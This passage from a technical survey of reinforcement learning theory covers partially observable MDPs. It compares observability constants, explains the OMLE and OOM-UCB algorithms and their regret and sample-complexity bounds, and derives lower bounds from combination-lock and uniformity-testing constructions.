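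Block MDPs are at the other extreme, where a single observation identifies the state. One state may still produce several observations, as when a camera takes many different pictures of one room. Block MDPs satisfy γ = 1, but their smallest singular value can be low, and Liu and colleagues guarantee only α ≥ 1/√O. The table compares three ways of measuring the same sensors. The last column describes a block MDP with ten states, each producing its own 100 observations with equal probability.

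| Constant | Medical test | Weak sensor | Block MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular value | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| α as Chen and colleagues define it | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1 |
| γ | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |

The perfect sensor of the block MDP is no better than the weak one when judged by its smallest singular value, because the length ‖·‖₂ of a probability vector shrinks when the probability is spread over many observations. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using a left inverse of M, which is a matrix that reverses the effect of M, and requiring that it enlarge errors by a factor of at most 1/α. They measure errors in the inferred state probabilities by the sum of their absolute values. They measure errors in the observation probabilities by computing this sum for each action sequence and then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. The left inverse only has to work for mixtures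 of states that the previous step's transitions can produce, so states that the agent cannot reach do not count.

Singular values can also overstate how well observations distinguish states. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) constructs a problem with two groups of n states. Half the time, the observation narrows the state down to two candidates, one from each group. Otherwise, the observation is a coin flip with a slight bias that depends on the group. For n = 10,000, the probability of heads is 50.25% in one group and 49.75% in the other. The ‖·‖₂ version of observability holds with a constant of at least 0.069 for every n, but γ is at most 1/(4√n), which is 0.0025 for n = 10,000. At that n, the uniform beliefs over the two groups are only about 0.014 apart in ‖·‖₂, even though they have no state in common, so a condition in that norm requires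 little separation between their observation distributions.

In the undercomplete case, Liu and colleagues bound the difference between the two constants:

α/√S ≤ γ ≤ 4√O × α.

The left-hand inequality holds because ‖v‖₁ is at least ‖v‖₂ for any vector and at most √S times ‖v‖₂ for a vector with S entries. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) also proves this inequality and uses it to go from singular values to observability. Chen and colleagues note that the choice of norm does not affect whether a class of problems is learnable in polynomially many episodes, but it matters when comparing bounds, because a factor of √S or √O in α becomes a factor of S or O in 1/α².

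The terms "revealing" and "decodable" also vary in meaning between papers. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) uses "revealing" for problems where a signal sometimes discloses the state exactly, which the weak sensor never does. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), a problem is L-step decodable if the last L observations and actions determine the present state. This condition uses recent history, whereas the m-step revealing condition uses future observations. Dobson and colleagues call a sensor ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state.

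### What the condition leaves out and whether it can be checked

The revealing condition is sufficient for learning in polynomially many episodes, but not necessary. If a building has two wings that are identical in every respect, including rewards, the robot never needs to know which one it is in. The condition still fails, because the emission matrix has two equal columns for each pair of matching rooms, and observing more steps does not distinguish them. The designer can fix this by merging the matching rooms into one state. A more substantial exception is that some problems in which a hidden type stays fixed throughout the episode are learnable without being revealing.

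The condition does not guarantee that the learner can recover the model, either. Jin and colleagues point out that a POMDP can satisfy it even when its transition and emission probabilities cannot be identified. The clinic that tests each patient once is an example, even though its test has α = 0.69. A learner that correctly predicts observations and rewards under every course of action can still act well. The guarantee also depends on the learner choosing its own actions. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating a policy's value from records of someone else's decisions can take exponentially many episodes even when the observations are revealing.

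When the emission matrix is known, standard software computes its smallest singular value quickly. The m-step matrix requires more computation because its size grows exponentially with m. With four actions and ten observations, it has 16,000 rows for m = 3 and 25.6 million for m = 5.

Computing the best γ is harder. In November 2026 Dobson and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every matrix unless P = NP. Their proof turns any network of n points and k links into a sensor whose latent states are the points. The sensor picks a link at random and reports it with a plus or minus sign. The sign is always plus if the latent state is one end of the link, always minus if it is the other end, and random if it is any other point. Suppose one belief is spread evenly over some set of points and another is spread evenly over the rest. Only links between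 the two sets help to distinguish these beliefs, because the signs from the two ends of a link inside either set cancel out. The hardest beliefs to tell apart therefore correspond to the division of the network with the fewest links between the two parts, relative to the product of the parts' sizes. If φ is that smallest ratio, then γ = nφ/(2k). Finding φ is a known NP-hard problem called sparsest cut.

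This result concerns exact values in the worst case. With few states, one can compute γ by solving a linear programme for each way of dividing the states into two groups. Twenty states require about half a million programmes, and each further state doubles the number. For larger problems, the smallest singular value gives a lower bound on γ through the inequality above, though the bound may be many times smaller than γ.

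Dobson and colleagues suggest decodability as an easier condition to check, since one linear programme gives the best ρ in polynomial time. Every γ-observable sensor is ρ-decodable with ρ = γ²/9. Decodability helps with planning, but it is too weak to guarantee efficient learning. With two latent states, guessing by coin toss is right half the time, so even the original combination lock is decodable with ρ = 1/2.

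A more basic difficulty is that the learner does not know the emission matrix, so the value of α has to come from elsewhere, such as a robot's sensor calibration or the published error rates of a medical test. The standard algorithm takes α as an input and considers only models that satisfy the condition. If the chosen value is too low, the guarantee still holds but requires more episodes. If it is too high, the algorithm may exclude the true model, and the guarantee no longer applies.

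## Learning by optimism and maximum likelihood

The main algorithms for revealing POMDPs score a candidate model only by how well it predicts observations, because the learner cannot see the latent states. Their analysis relies on writing the POMDP in a form that does not refer to latent states.

### Histories as products of matrices

Let u be the vector whose entry for each latent state s is the joint probability, given the agent's actions, of the observations so far and of the environment now being in s. Rescaling u to sum to 1 gives the belief. When the agent observes o and takes action a, u becomes T_a D_o u. The diagonal matrix D_o multiplies the entry for each state s by P(o | s), and the transition matrix T_a, whose columns correspond to current states, moves the result forward by one step.

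The learner cannot measure u. But v = Eu gives the probability that the observations so far have occurred and that the next one will be each possible observation, and the learner can count those frequencies. If the emission matrix E has rank S, it has a left inverse E⁺, for which E⁺E is the identity, so u = E⁺v. Substituting this gives a rule that updates v directly:

v′ = B(o, a) v, with B(o, a) = E′ T_a D_o E⁺,

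where E′ is the emission matrix of the next step. The matrix B(o, a) is an observable operator. If v₁ lists the probabilities of the first observation, then

P(o₁, …, o_H | a₁, …, a_{H−1}) = the entry for o_H in B(o_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ⋯ B(o₁, a₁) v₁.

Herbert Jaeger developed such operator models in 2000, and Jin and colleagues trace the idea back to automata theory of the 1960s.

Take the medical test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, given repeatedly to a patient whose condition does not change. The operator for a positive result has the rows (0.82, −0.08) and (0.18, 0.08). At a prevalence of 10%, the first result is positive with probability 0.17, so the probability of two positives is

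0.82 × 0.17 − 0.08 × 0.83 = 0.073.

This is the same 7.3% as before, but the calculation does not refer to illness. The operator is not a table of probabilities, because it has a negative entry. Single tests cannot rule out the rival model, which has a prevalence of 20%, a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 95%. Under that model, the first row is (0.6675, −0.0325) and the answer is 8.65%.

The clinic can find the operator by testing each patient three times. The two entries x and y of its first row satisfy

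0.073x + 0.097y = 0.0521 and 0.097x + 0.733y = 0.0209.

The coefficients are the shares of patients with each combination of first and second results. The right-hand side is the share with three positive results in one equation, and the share with a negative result followed by two positive ones in the other. The clinic can observe all these shares. The solution is x = 0.82 and y = −0.08.

1/α enters through the inverse E⁺. The columns of E′ and T_a sum to one and the entries of D_o are at most one, so multiplying a vector by any of these three matrices never increases the sum of its entries' absolute values. Liu and colleagues show that E⁺ can increase this sum by a factor of up to √S/α.

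An error in v grows by a factor of at most √S/α over the rest of the episode, however long that is, when summed over everything that could happen under any one policy. This is because when two operators multiply, the E⁺ of the later one cancels the E of the earlier one, leaving only the first inverse in the chain. A history of H steps contains about H operators, so without this cancellation errors could grow by (√S/α)^H, and the guarantees below would be exponential in H.

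### Dropping the latent states altogether

When there are more states than observations, E has no left inverse, and v has to cover more than the next observation. Predictive state representations (PSRs), which Michael Littman and Richard Sutton introduced in 2001, provide the general form. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (Chen, Bai and Mei, 2022) uses them to treat many kinds of POMDP at once.

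A PSR is built from tests. A test (not the medical kind) is a sequence of future observations together with the actions between them, and its probability is the chance of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests is a core set if the probability of every other test is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that do not depend on the history. In the clinic, "the next result is positive" and "the next result is negative" form a core set. Whatever a patient's earlier results were, the chance of two more positives is 0.82 times the chance that the next result is positive, minus 0.08 times the chance that it is negative. The vector of core-test probabilities is called the predictive state, and it replaces the belief. For an m-step revealing POMDP, the core tests are the possible sequences of the next m observations.

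The rank of a PSR is the dimension of the space spanned by its predictive states. For a POMDP, the rank is at most S, because the probability of any test is an average over the S latent states, weighted by the belief. The rank can be lower than S. For example, a building with two identical wings has twice as many latent states as a building with one wing, but both produce the same observations, so their predictive states are the same. PSRs are also more general than POMDPs, because their definition doesn't require latent states.

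### Counting triples of observations

The first algorithm, OOM-UCB (observable operator model with upper confidence bound), solves equations like those of the clinic. Jin and colleagues published it in 2020 for single-step revealing POMDPs. In each round it selects the most favourable model that still fits the data, and that model's best policy. Then, for every step h and every pair of actions, it plays this policy up to step h − 2, takes the two actions and records the observations at steps h − 1, h and h + 1. A round takes about HA² episodes. The algorithm then keeps the models whose operators satisfy the equations to within a tolerance that allows for sampling error.

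OOM-UCB finds an ε-optimal policy within poly(H, S, A, O, 1/α)/ε² episodes. According to Jin and colleagues, this was the first such guarantee for a class of POMDPs in which the learner has to explore deliberately. Earlier methods assumed that random actions, or any policy under consideration, would reach every state often enough.

However, the forced pairs of actions reduce reward, and the algorithm never stops taking them. To limit regret, the learner has to explore for N episodes and then keep to the policy it has found. Its regret is up to N during exploration and about K/√N afterwards, so the best N and the resulting regret are both of order K^(2/3). Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, this regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 at a rate of √K. The method also uses the left inverse of E, so it only applies to problems with at least as many observations as states.

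### OMLE line by line

In 2022, Liu and colleagues removed both limitations with optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which replaces the equations with a single test of likelihood. The learner knows S, A, O, H and α. A model θ consists of a starting distribution and tables of transition and emission probabilities. The single-step version works as follows.

1. Let C₁ be the set of all models of the given size whose emission matrices have a smallest singular value of at least α at every step. Start with no data.
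2. In episode k, find the model θ_k in C_k and the policy π_k that together give the highest expected reward.
3. Play π_k for one episode and record the history τ_k.
4. Let C_{k+1} contain every model θ in C₁ for which

Σᵢ log P_θ(τᵢ) ≥ max over θ′ of Σᵢ log P_θ′(τᵢ) − β,

where the sums run over the k episodes so far. Go back to line 2.

Here P_θ(τᵢ) is the probability of the history τᵢ if the model is θ and the agent follows πᵢ. The policy's own probabilities contribute the same factor for every model, so they cancel, and the test compares only what the models imply about the environment. The slack is

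β = c × (H(S²A + SO) log(SAOHK) + log(K/δ)),

with c a constant and δ the tolerated chance of failure.

With β = 0, the algorithm would keep only the models that fit best. With β = 10, it keeps a model unless some other model makes the data more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. If the clinic tests every patient twice, the true model gains an average of 0.0033 in log-likelihood per patient over the rival with a prevalence of 20%, so at β = 10 the algorithm discards the rival after about 3,000 patients.

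Line 2 makes the algorithm explore. A model that predicts a high reward stays in the set as long as the data are compatible with it, and the learner tries out its best policy. Either the policy earns roughly that reward, or its episodes count against the model. Line 3 involves no forced actions, so the learner always follows a policy that could be the best one. Liu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

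(S²AO ÷ α²) × √(K(S²A + SO)) × a polynomial in H,

up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ. No algorithm can improve on the growth with √K. As with any regret bound, it follows that a uniform mixture of the policies played is ε-optimal once K is of order 1/ε².

### Random actions for m-step problems

If a single observation is not informative enough, following π_k may not give the learner the data it needs. In the corridor of four squares, for example, a learner that only moved east would never correct a model that confused the fourth square with a certain mixture of the first and second.

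The m-step version of OMLE therefore changes line 3. For each h from 0 to H − m, the learner follows π_k for h steps and then acts at random until the end of the episode. This takes H − m + 1 episodes per round, and the likelihood test uses all of them. C₁ now contains the models whose m-step matrices have a smallest singular value of at least α. In the corridor, m is 2, and for each h, the first random action is a move west in half the episodes.

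Liu and colleagues prove that the losses of the policies π₁, …, π_K then add up to at most √K times a polynomial in S, O, H, 1/α and A^m. The factor A^m comes from acting at random. With four actions and m = 3, for example, a particular pair of informative actions comes up on average once in 16 attempts. Some exponential dependence on m is unavoidable, because the lock that reveals its state only at the end is m-step revealing with m = H.

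The learner abandons each policy partway through most episodes, so the sum of losses isn't its regret. Its regret grows in proportion to K unless it stops exploring, and stopping at the best time again gives regret that grows as K^(2/3). The guarantee for finding a good policy is unaffected. For small m, that guarantee was the first of its kind for POMDPs with more states than observations.

### Why the regret grows only as √K

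The proof of the √K bound begins by showing that the true model stays in the set. For any wrong model, the ratio of the data's likelihood under that model to its likelihood under the true model is at most 1 on average over the data, even though the learner chooses each policy based on earlier episodes. If there were only N models, then by Markov's inequality each wrong model's ratio would exceed N/δ with probability at most δ/N. So with probability at least 1 − δ, none of them would beat the true model by more than log N + log(1/δ) in log-likelihood.

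A fine grid is enough to cover the infinitely many models. Liu and colleagues round every table entry up to the next grid value, so no history has a lower probability under the rounded model than under the original. A model has about H(S²A + SO) entries, so log N is that number times a logarithm. Requiring the bound to hold in all K episodes adds log K, which gives the formula for β.

As long as the true model is in C_k, the highest value that line 2 can find is at least V*. Writing V_θ(π) for the value of π under model θ, this means

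V* − V(π_k) ≤ V_{θ_k}(π_k) − V(π_k) ≤ H × Σ_τ |P_{θ_k}(τ) − P(τ)|,

where P(τ) is the true probability of the history τ under π_k. The second inequality holds because an episode's reward is at most H. A policy can therefore fall short only if its model mispredicts what happens when the agent follows it. If the model implies a reward of 15 over 20 steps and the policy earns 12 on average, the prediction error is at least 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15.

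The likelihood test limits these errors only for policies the learner has already played. A standard argument shows that if θ_k passes the test, its squared prediction errors for π₁, …, π_{k−1} add up to at most a constant times β. After 100β episodes, the typical error on these policies is at most about 0.1, up to a constant factor. But the regret depends on the error for the new policy π_k, which can be large even if the model predicts the old policies well.

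To connect the two, the proof expresses prediction errors in terms of errors in the operators. It swaps the true operators for those of θ_k one step at a time. Each swap leaves a term in which the true operators produce a vector v from the first part of the history, the error in one operator acts on v, and the later operators magnify the result by at most √S/α. The error in an operator is a matrix, so once it maps S linearly independent vectors v to small vectors, it can map another vector to a large one only if that vector is much longer or points in a direction that the S vectors barely cover.

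The clinic has two states, so two beliefs are enough. A belief of 88% in illness equals 2.1 times a belief of 47% minus 1.1 times a belief of 10%. If the model's operator is nearly right at 10% and 47%, the error at 88% is at most 1.1 times the first error plus 2.1 times the second.

New policies can therefore produce only a limited number of surprises. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how long a sequence of choices can go on being surprising in this sense. Liu and colleagues prove a version for sums of absolute errors. Let w_k stand for the error in the k-th model and x_t for the vector that episode t visits, both of bounded length in d dimensions. If

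Σ_{t<k} |w_k · x_t| ≤ √k for every k,

then Σ_{t≤k} |w_t · x_t| is at most of order d√k, up to logarithms. The condition concerns the current model's errors on past episodes, which the likelihood test controls, and the conclusion concerns each model's error on its own episode, which determines the regret.

The proof doesn't require the learner to estimate every operator accurately, which Jin and colleagues note would be impossible because some states may be almost unreachable under every policy. The proof weights each error by the probability of reaching the place where it matters, so an error about an almost unreachable state has almost no effect.

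The factor 1/α appears twice in the proof, once when later operators magnify an error and once in inferring operator errors from prediction errors. The regret bound therefore contains 1/α². The sample complexity grows with the square of the regret bound, so it contains 1/α⁴, which is 10,000 for the weak sensor with α = 0.1.

### B-stability and the sharper bounds

Chen, Bai and Mei removed one of these two factors in December 2022. Their condition, B-stability, directly limits how much errors can grow. Take two predictive states at some step and use the operators to work out the probabilities of everything that can follow. A PSR is B-stable with constant Λ if, under any policy, the difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most Λ times the difference between the two predictive states. For any B-stable PSR of rank d, OMLE finds an ε-optimal policy within a number of episodes of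 order

d A U H² log N × Λ² ÷ ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. U is the number of action sequences in the core tests, which is A^(m−1) for m-step problems. N is the number of grid points needed to cover the candidate models, and the total reward per episode is at most 1.

| Condition | Λ is at most | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| m-step revealing, α as a singular value | √S/α | S²A^m H² log N ÷ (α²ε²) |
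| m-step revealing, α as in the 2023 paper on lower bounds | 1/α | SA^m H² log N ÷ (α²ε²) |
| m-step decodable: the last m observations and the actions between them fix the state | 1 | SA^m H² log N ÷ ε² |

With no restriction on the tables, log N is about H(S²A + SO). If O is at least SA, the second term dominates, and the bound in the middle row becomes S²OA^m H³/(α²ε²). The version with singular values has an extra factor of S. The middle row's bound follows from the same cancellation of inverses as before and uses the same α as the known lower bounds. Decodable problems need not be revealing, and the result in the last row answered a question that earlier work on them had left open.

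The improvement has two sources. Earlier proofs bounded the effect of the later operators immediately, then incurred another factor from the inverse when estimating the operator errors. Chen, Bai and Mei keep the later operators attached to each error throughout, so Λ enters only once. They also work with squared errors, which the likelihood test's guarantee bounds directly. With squared errors, the eluder argument gives √(dk) instead of d√k, which reduces the number of episodes by a factor of d. They give the previous rate for m-step revealing POMDPs as S⁴A^(6m−4)H⁶ log N ÷ (α⁴ε²). The single-step regret bound above would add a factor of O². With four actions and m = 2, A^(6m−4) is 65,536, compared with 16 for A^m.

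These bounds compare well with exhaustive search on a small problem with two states, four actions, the medical test as the sensor and ε = 0.1. With ten steps, the formula in the middle row gives about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, while exhaustive search needs about 21 billion. With 20 steps, the formula gives about 320 million and exhaustive search needs about 4 × 10¹⁶.

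For larger problems, the bounds are far from practical. With 100 states, 100 observations, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes even for a perfect sensor (α = 1). A learner that knew its sensor was perfect would need only 8 million episodes with an algorithm for visible states. Most of that difference comes from log N, which is about 2.2 million here because the learner considers every possible table. log N can be much smaller if the learner knows more. A robot with a calibrated sensor and a map may have only one unknown number, the chance that a move fails, and log N is then a single logarithm.

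OMLE isn't the only algorithm with this guarantee. Explorative Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D) does not commit to one optimistic model. It keeps a weight for every model on a grid and chooses two distributions over policies, one for exploring and one for the final answer. It chooses them to minimise, for the worst possible model,

loss of the final policy − γ × information gained by exploring.

The information term measures how differently the candidate model and the currently weighted models predict the exploratory episodes, and γ sets its importance. If the final policy would do badly under some model, the exploratory episodes must therefore be able to distinguish that model from the currently weighted ones. After each episode, E2D multiplies each model's weight by a power of the episode's likelihood under that model. Model-based optimistic posterior sampling (MOPS) instead draws a model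 at random, with a probability that increases with both the model's likelihood and the reward it predicts.

The differences between the three guarantees are small. The E2D bound avoids one logarithmic factor of the OMLE bound, but E2D needs the grid as an input and a limit on the rank of every candidate model, while OMLE needs a limit only on the rank of the true model. A variant of E2D learns a model that predicts well under every policy. A clinic could use this variant to run one set of trials and decide afterwards how to weigh side effects against cures.

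This rate still appears to be the best known for revealing POMDPs in general. The survey of related work in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, which extends to 2026, cites the OMLE analyses of 2022 and 2023 for near-optimal policies in episodic problems and mentions no sharper rate. This suggests, but does not prove, that none has been found.

### The cost of the optimistic step

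These bounds do not include computing time, and OMLE is not computationally efficient because line 2 searches over all remaining models and all policies. Even for a single known model, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and no polynomial-time method is known. Liu and colleagues note that the obvious implementation, which computes the best policy for every model on a grid, takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO. In the small problem with ten steps, that exponent is 200, and e²⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁷. A fast simulator could run the 40 million episodes, but the computation needed between one episode and the next would be infeasible.

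The algorithm by Jin and colleagues for deterministic starting states and transitions is an exception. It needs only polynomially many episodes and polynomial computing time, both of order

H²SA log(HSA/δ) ÷ min{ε/(H√O), ξ}²,

where ξ is the smallest distance between the observation distributions of two states. The learner still has to explore, but each sequence of actions leads to a single state, so it can repeat the sequence and average the observations. For random transitions, faster methods rely on approximate planning with a short window of recent history.

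### When a good fit means the right parameters

OMLE guarantees a good policy, but the model behind that policy may have the wrong transition and emission tables. That matters to someone who wants to interpret the latent states or reuse the model with a different reward. It also matters for tasks that never end, because existing methods for near-optimal behaviour in such tasks mostly rely on accurate tables. Whether these tasks require accurate tables is an open question, according to *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*.

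The paper considers one long run of n steps and any model whose log-likelihood is at most G below that of the true model. It does not matter how the learner found this model. Under suitable conditions, all its table entries are correct to within a constant times

√((G + p log n + log(1/δ)) ÷ n),

where p is of the order of the number of free parameters, and the logarithms omit constants and the number of observations. Quadrupling the length of the run therefore roughly halves the error. The result holds up to a renumbering of the latent states, since no data could reveal which state the modeller called "ill".

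Four conditions apply when there are at least as many observations as states. The emission matrix must be revealing. The agent's policy may depend only on the latest observation and must take every action with some minimum probability. Under this policy, the environment must keep returning to every state, and the effect of its starting state must fade at a steady rate. The transition matrix of every action must have full rank, with its smallest singular value bounded away from zero, though an appendix relaxes this requirement.

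The clinic that tests each patient once shows why the last condition matters. Its successive results come from unrelated patients, which is equivalent to an environment that draws a new state at random at every step. All columns of the transition matrix are then equal, so its rank is 1. Past observations give no information about the present state, so the likelihood can't distinguish the clinic's two models. OMLE assumes nothing about the transition matrix, because it needs only correct predictions.

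The conditions are stricter when there are more states than observations. The agent must regularly use action sequences that make the next m observations informative, and any two states must differ in their immediate observations. Even then, learning the tables to an accuracy of about 1/S takes a number of observations exponential in S in some POMDPs. In these examples, future observations separate the latent states but past ones hardly do, so some differences between states almost never affect the agent's predictions. The paper therefore also requires that histories of moderate length separate the states to a degree that is at worst polynomially small in S. The number of observations needed is then polynomial, provided the other constants are too. The m-step revealing condition doesn't require anything similar of past observations.

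These results do not automatically apply to the data that OMLE collects, because its policies depend on the whole history and may never take some actions. The paper describes what a good policy for recovering parameters looks like but gives no practical method for finding one when the model is unknown.

### Adaptive opponents and quantum memories

The likelihood test needs only a set of models that assign probabilities to histories, so it transfers easily to other settings. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies it to games against an opponent who adapts to the learner but has limited memory. Performance is measured by policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy. The algorithm alternates between estimation and optimistic planning in epochs, and its bound assumes that a window of several observations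 reveals errors in the joint model of environment and opponent. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) follows the same scheme for quantum hidden Markov models, in which the latent state is a quantum system. The agent keeps a set of plausible quantum models around the one that best fits its data, and in each episode it plays the best policy for the most favourable model in the set.

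## How many trials are unavoidable when observations are informative

The number of episodes OMLE needs on a revealing POMDP grows with the product of S², O, A^m, 1/α² and 1/ε². A better algorithm might avoid some of these factors, and only a lower bound for revealing problems can show which ones are unavoidable. The plain combination lock can't provide such a bound because its observations carry no information about the latent state.

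### The first lower bounds

Liu and colleagues proved two lower bounds in the 2022 paper that introduced OMLE. The first concerns single-step revealing problems with a fixed, small number of states and observations. To find a 1/2-optimal policy with probability at least 1/6, any algorithm needs on the order of

min{1/(αH), A^(H−1)} episodes.

The limit of 1/(αH) arises naturally in a lock whose sensor reveals the state with probability α and otherwise returns a blank. An episode of H steps contains an informative observation with probability at most αH, so the learner waits about 1/(αH) episodes for the first one. Until then, it can only guess the secret sequence, which takes about A^(H−1) episodes. The second bound, A^(m−1), holds for m-step problems and comes from the lock that reveals its state only at the end.

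These bounds are small. With α = 0.01 and 20 steps, 1/(αH) is five episodes. Neither bound contains S, O or ε. Problems with a visible state are also revealing, so their lower bound of SAH/ε² carries over (with rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1). Chen and colleagues note a further bound of OA/ε² from contextual bandits, where the agent sees one of O signs at random and must learn the best action for each sign separately.

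Each bound comes from a different problem, so together they prove only that the worst case is about as hard as the hardest of these problems. Ignoring constants, with 10 states, 100 observations, five actions, 20 steps and α = ε = 0.01, the largest bound is SAH/ε², or 10 million episodes, while the guarantee for OMLE is about 6 × 10¹⁶.

### A tree, a lock and a revealing action

In 2023 Chen and colleagues combined the difficulties in a single family of problems, so that their effects on the required number of trials multiply. The simplest version is two-step revealing.

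The agent starts at the root of a binary tree with about S/2 leaves, and it always sees where in the tree it is. It can wait, go left or go right. From a leaf, it can enter a combination lock with a good and a bad state. If it enters from one secret leaf, at one secret step and with one secret action, it reaches the good state with probability ε. Any other entry always leads to the bad state.

Inside the lock, both states look the same, and only a secret sequence of actions keeps the agent in the good one. At step H the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad state.

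The agent can also take a revealing action, and it knows from the start which action this is. It then sees one informative observation and earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The environment draws this observation uniformly from a set whose size is of order O if the agent was in the bad state, and from a nearly uniform distribution if it was in the good state.

Finally, the agent can stay at the root for the whole episode and collect (1 + ε)/4. With ε = 0.08, staying earns 0.27. Entering the lock by an ordinary entrance earns 0.25 on average, and using the secret entrance and the secret sequence earns 0.29. The family also includes an environment with no secret entrance, where staying is best. Choosing wrongly between staying and entering loses at least 0.02. To come within 0.01 of the best policy in every environment, the learner therefore has to find out whether a secret entrance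 exists.

### Telling uniform from nearly uniform

To keep the formulas simple, suppose the revealing action has exactly O possible results, grouped into pairs. Under the uniform distribution, each result has probability 1/O. The nearly uniform distribution gives one member of each pair probability (1 + σ)/O and the other (1 − σ)/O. The learner does not know which member is more likely, and in the proof a separate coin toss decides this for each pair.

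Statisticians call the task of distinguishing these two cases uniformity testing. A single draw does not help, because after averaging over the coin tosses every result is equally likely in both cases. The evidence comes from repeated results, since two draws match with probability 1/O under the uniform distribution and (1 + σ²)/O under the nearly uniform one.

Among n draws there are about n²/2 pairs of draws, so a uniform distribution produces about n²/(2O) coincidences, with a standard deviation of about n/√(2O). The nearly uniform distribution adds σ²n²/(2O) coincidences on average. This excess stands out from chance variation only when

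n is at least about √(2O) ÷ σ².

With 100 possible results and σ = 0.1, the test needs about 1,400 draws. A learner that knew which 50 results were likelier would need only about 100, since it could count how often any of those 50 came up and check whether the rate was 55% or 50%. Working out the likelier member of every pair would take about 5,000 draws, because each of the 50 pairs needs about 100. Detecting that a distribution is uneven therefore takes fewer draws than learning its pattern. Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that the rate √O/σ² is the best possible for the test.

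Adding up Kullback–Leibler divergences, as in the casino argument, would miss the factor √O. That method compares the uniform distribution with one particular pattern, against which each draw gives evidence of about σ²/2, so it proves only that the learner needs about 1/σ² draws. Chen and colleagues compare the uniform distribution with the average over all patterns instead, using a method developed by the statistician Yuri Ingster. The calculation takes two patterns at random and measures their overlap, which is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the average of

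exp(n × σ² × overlap)

over all choices of the two patterns is close to 1, then n draws are not enough to tell the cases apart.

A pattern's overlap with itself is 1. Two random patterns on 50 pairs agree about as often as they disagree, so their overlap is typically about ±1/√50, or ±0.14. This makes the exponent smaller by a factor of √50, so the learner needs about √50 times as many draws. In general, the factor is the square root of the number of pairs, which is of order √O.

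### Assembling the bound

Even through the secret entrance, the agent reaches the good state only with probability ε. If it then takes the revealing action, the result comes from the nearly uniform distribution with probability ε and from the uniform one otherwise. This mixture has the same pattern as before, but with σε in place of σ, so testing one entrance takes about √O/(σε)² episodes. Chen and colleagues show that 1/α is at most 1 + 2/σ in these problems, so σ is about twice α and the test takes √O/(α²ε²) episodes, up to a constant.

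The number of possible entrances is of order SAH, for the choice of leaf, action and step. An episode can test only one of them, so the costs add up to

SAH × √O ÷ (α²ε²).

A learner could also ignore the revealing action, guess the secret sequence and look at the rewards. The proof uses only entrances in the first half of the episode, which leave about H/2 secret actions to guess. Guessing across all entrances then takes about SA^(H/2)H/ε² episodes. The lower bound is the smaller of this number and the number of episodes needed with the revealing action.

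Under the single-step condition, every observation in the lock must carry information, so Chen and colleagues remove the revealing action and let the lock produce a draw at every step. The draw is uniform in the bad state and nearly uniform in the good one. An episode can now contain almost H draws, but this hardly helps the learner, because draws are useful only while the agent is still in the good state. An agent that does not know the secret sequence guesses each action correctly with probability 1/A. With five actions, an episode through the right entrance gives on average at most 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25 draws before the first wrong action takes effect.

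The resulting theorem holds for O ≥ S ≥ 5, A ≥ 3, H ≥ 4 log₂ S, α ≤ 1/(5H) and ε ≤ 0.01. Any algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 3/4 on every problem in the family needs at least

c × min{S√O AH ÷ (α²ε²), SA^(H/2)H ÷ ε²} episodes,

where c is a fixed constant.

The limit on α keeps the draws within one episode from adding up to strong evidence. Together, they can raise the odds that the agent is in the good state by a factor of at most about 1.65. The limit also makes the theorem narrower than the formula suggests. The conditions on S and H imply that an episode has at least ten steps, so α can be at most 0.02, and the theorem covers neither the medical test with α = 0.64 nor the weak sensor with α = 0.1.

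In the example with 10 states and α = ε = 0.01, the first term gives 10¹² episodes, compared with 10⁷ from the older bounds. The exponential cap applies only when α falls below about 0.002, where observations are so uninformative that guessing the sequence is quicker than using them.

These figures leave out constants, and the constant in the proof is very small. The explicit bound that Chen and colleagues derive guarantees a minimum of only about 50,000 episodes in this example. The theorem is much more useful for understanding how the required number of episodes grows than for estimating that number in a particular problem.

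### Problems that take several steps to reveal the state

For m ≥ 2, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of

(c ÷ m) × min{max(S^1.5, SA) × √O A^(m−1) H ÷ (α²ε²), SA^(H/2)H ÷ ε²},

with a different constant c. It requires O ≥ S ≥ 10, A ≥ 3, H ≥ 8 log₂ S + 2m, α ≤ 0.1 and ε ≤ 0.01. The limit on α no longer depends on H, because the revealing action provides only one informative draw per episode.

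The maximum in this formula comes from two versions of the lock. In one, the agent can take a revealing action only every m − 1 steps. After entering, it must guess m − 2 secret actions, and a single mistake puts it in the bad state before it can run the test. On the order of A actions look revealing, but only one works, and the others give a uniformly random observation whatever the state. The guesses contribute a factor of A^(m−2), the search for the working action a factor of A, and the choice of action at the entrance another A. Together they give A^m, so the bound is SA^m√O H/(α²ε²).

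The other version provides the extra √S. It replaces the single lock with a number of parallel locks proportional to S, all with the same secret sequence. The environment sends the agent to one of them at random, and the agent sees the lock's label before it takes the revealing action. Each lock has its own pattern of likelier results, so the agent can't use draws from one lock to learn the pattern in another.

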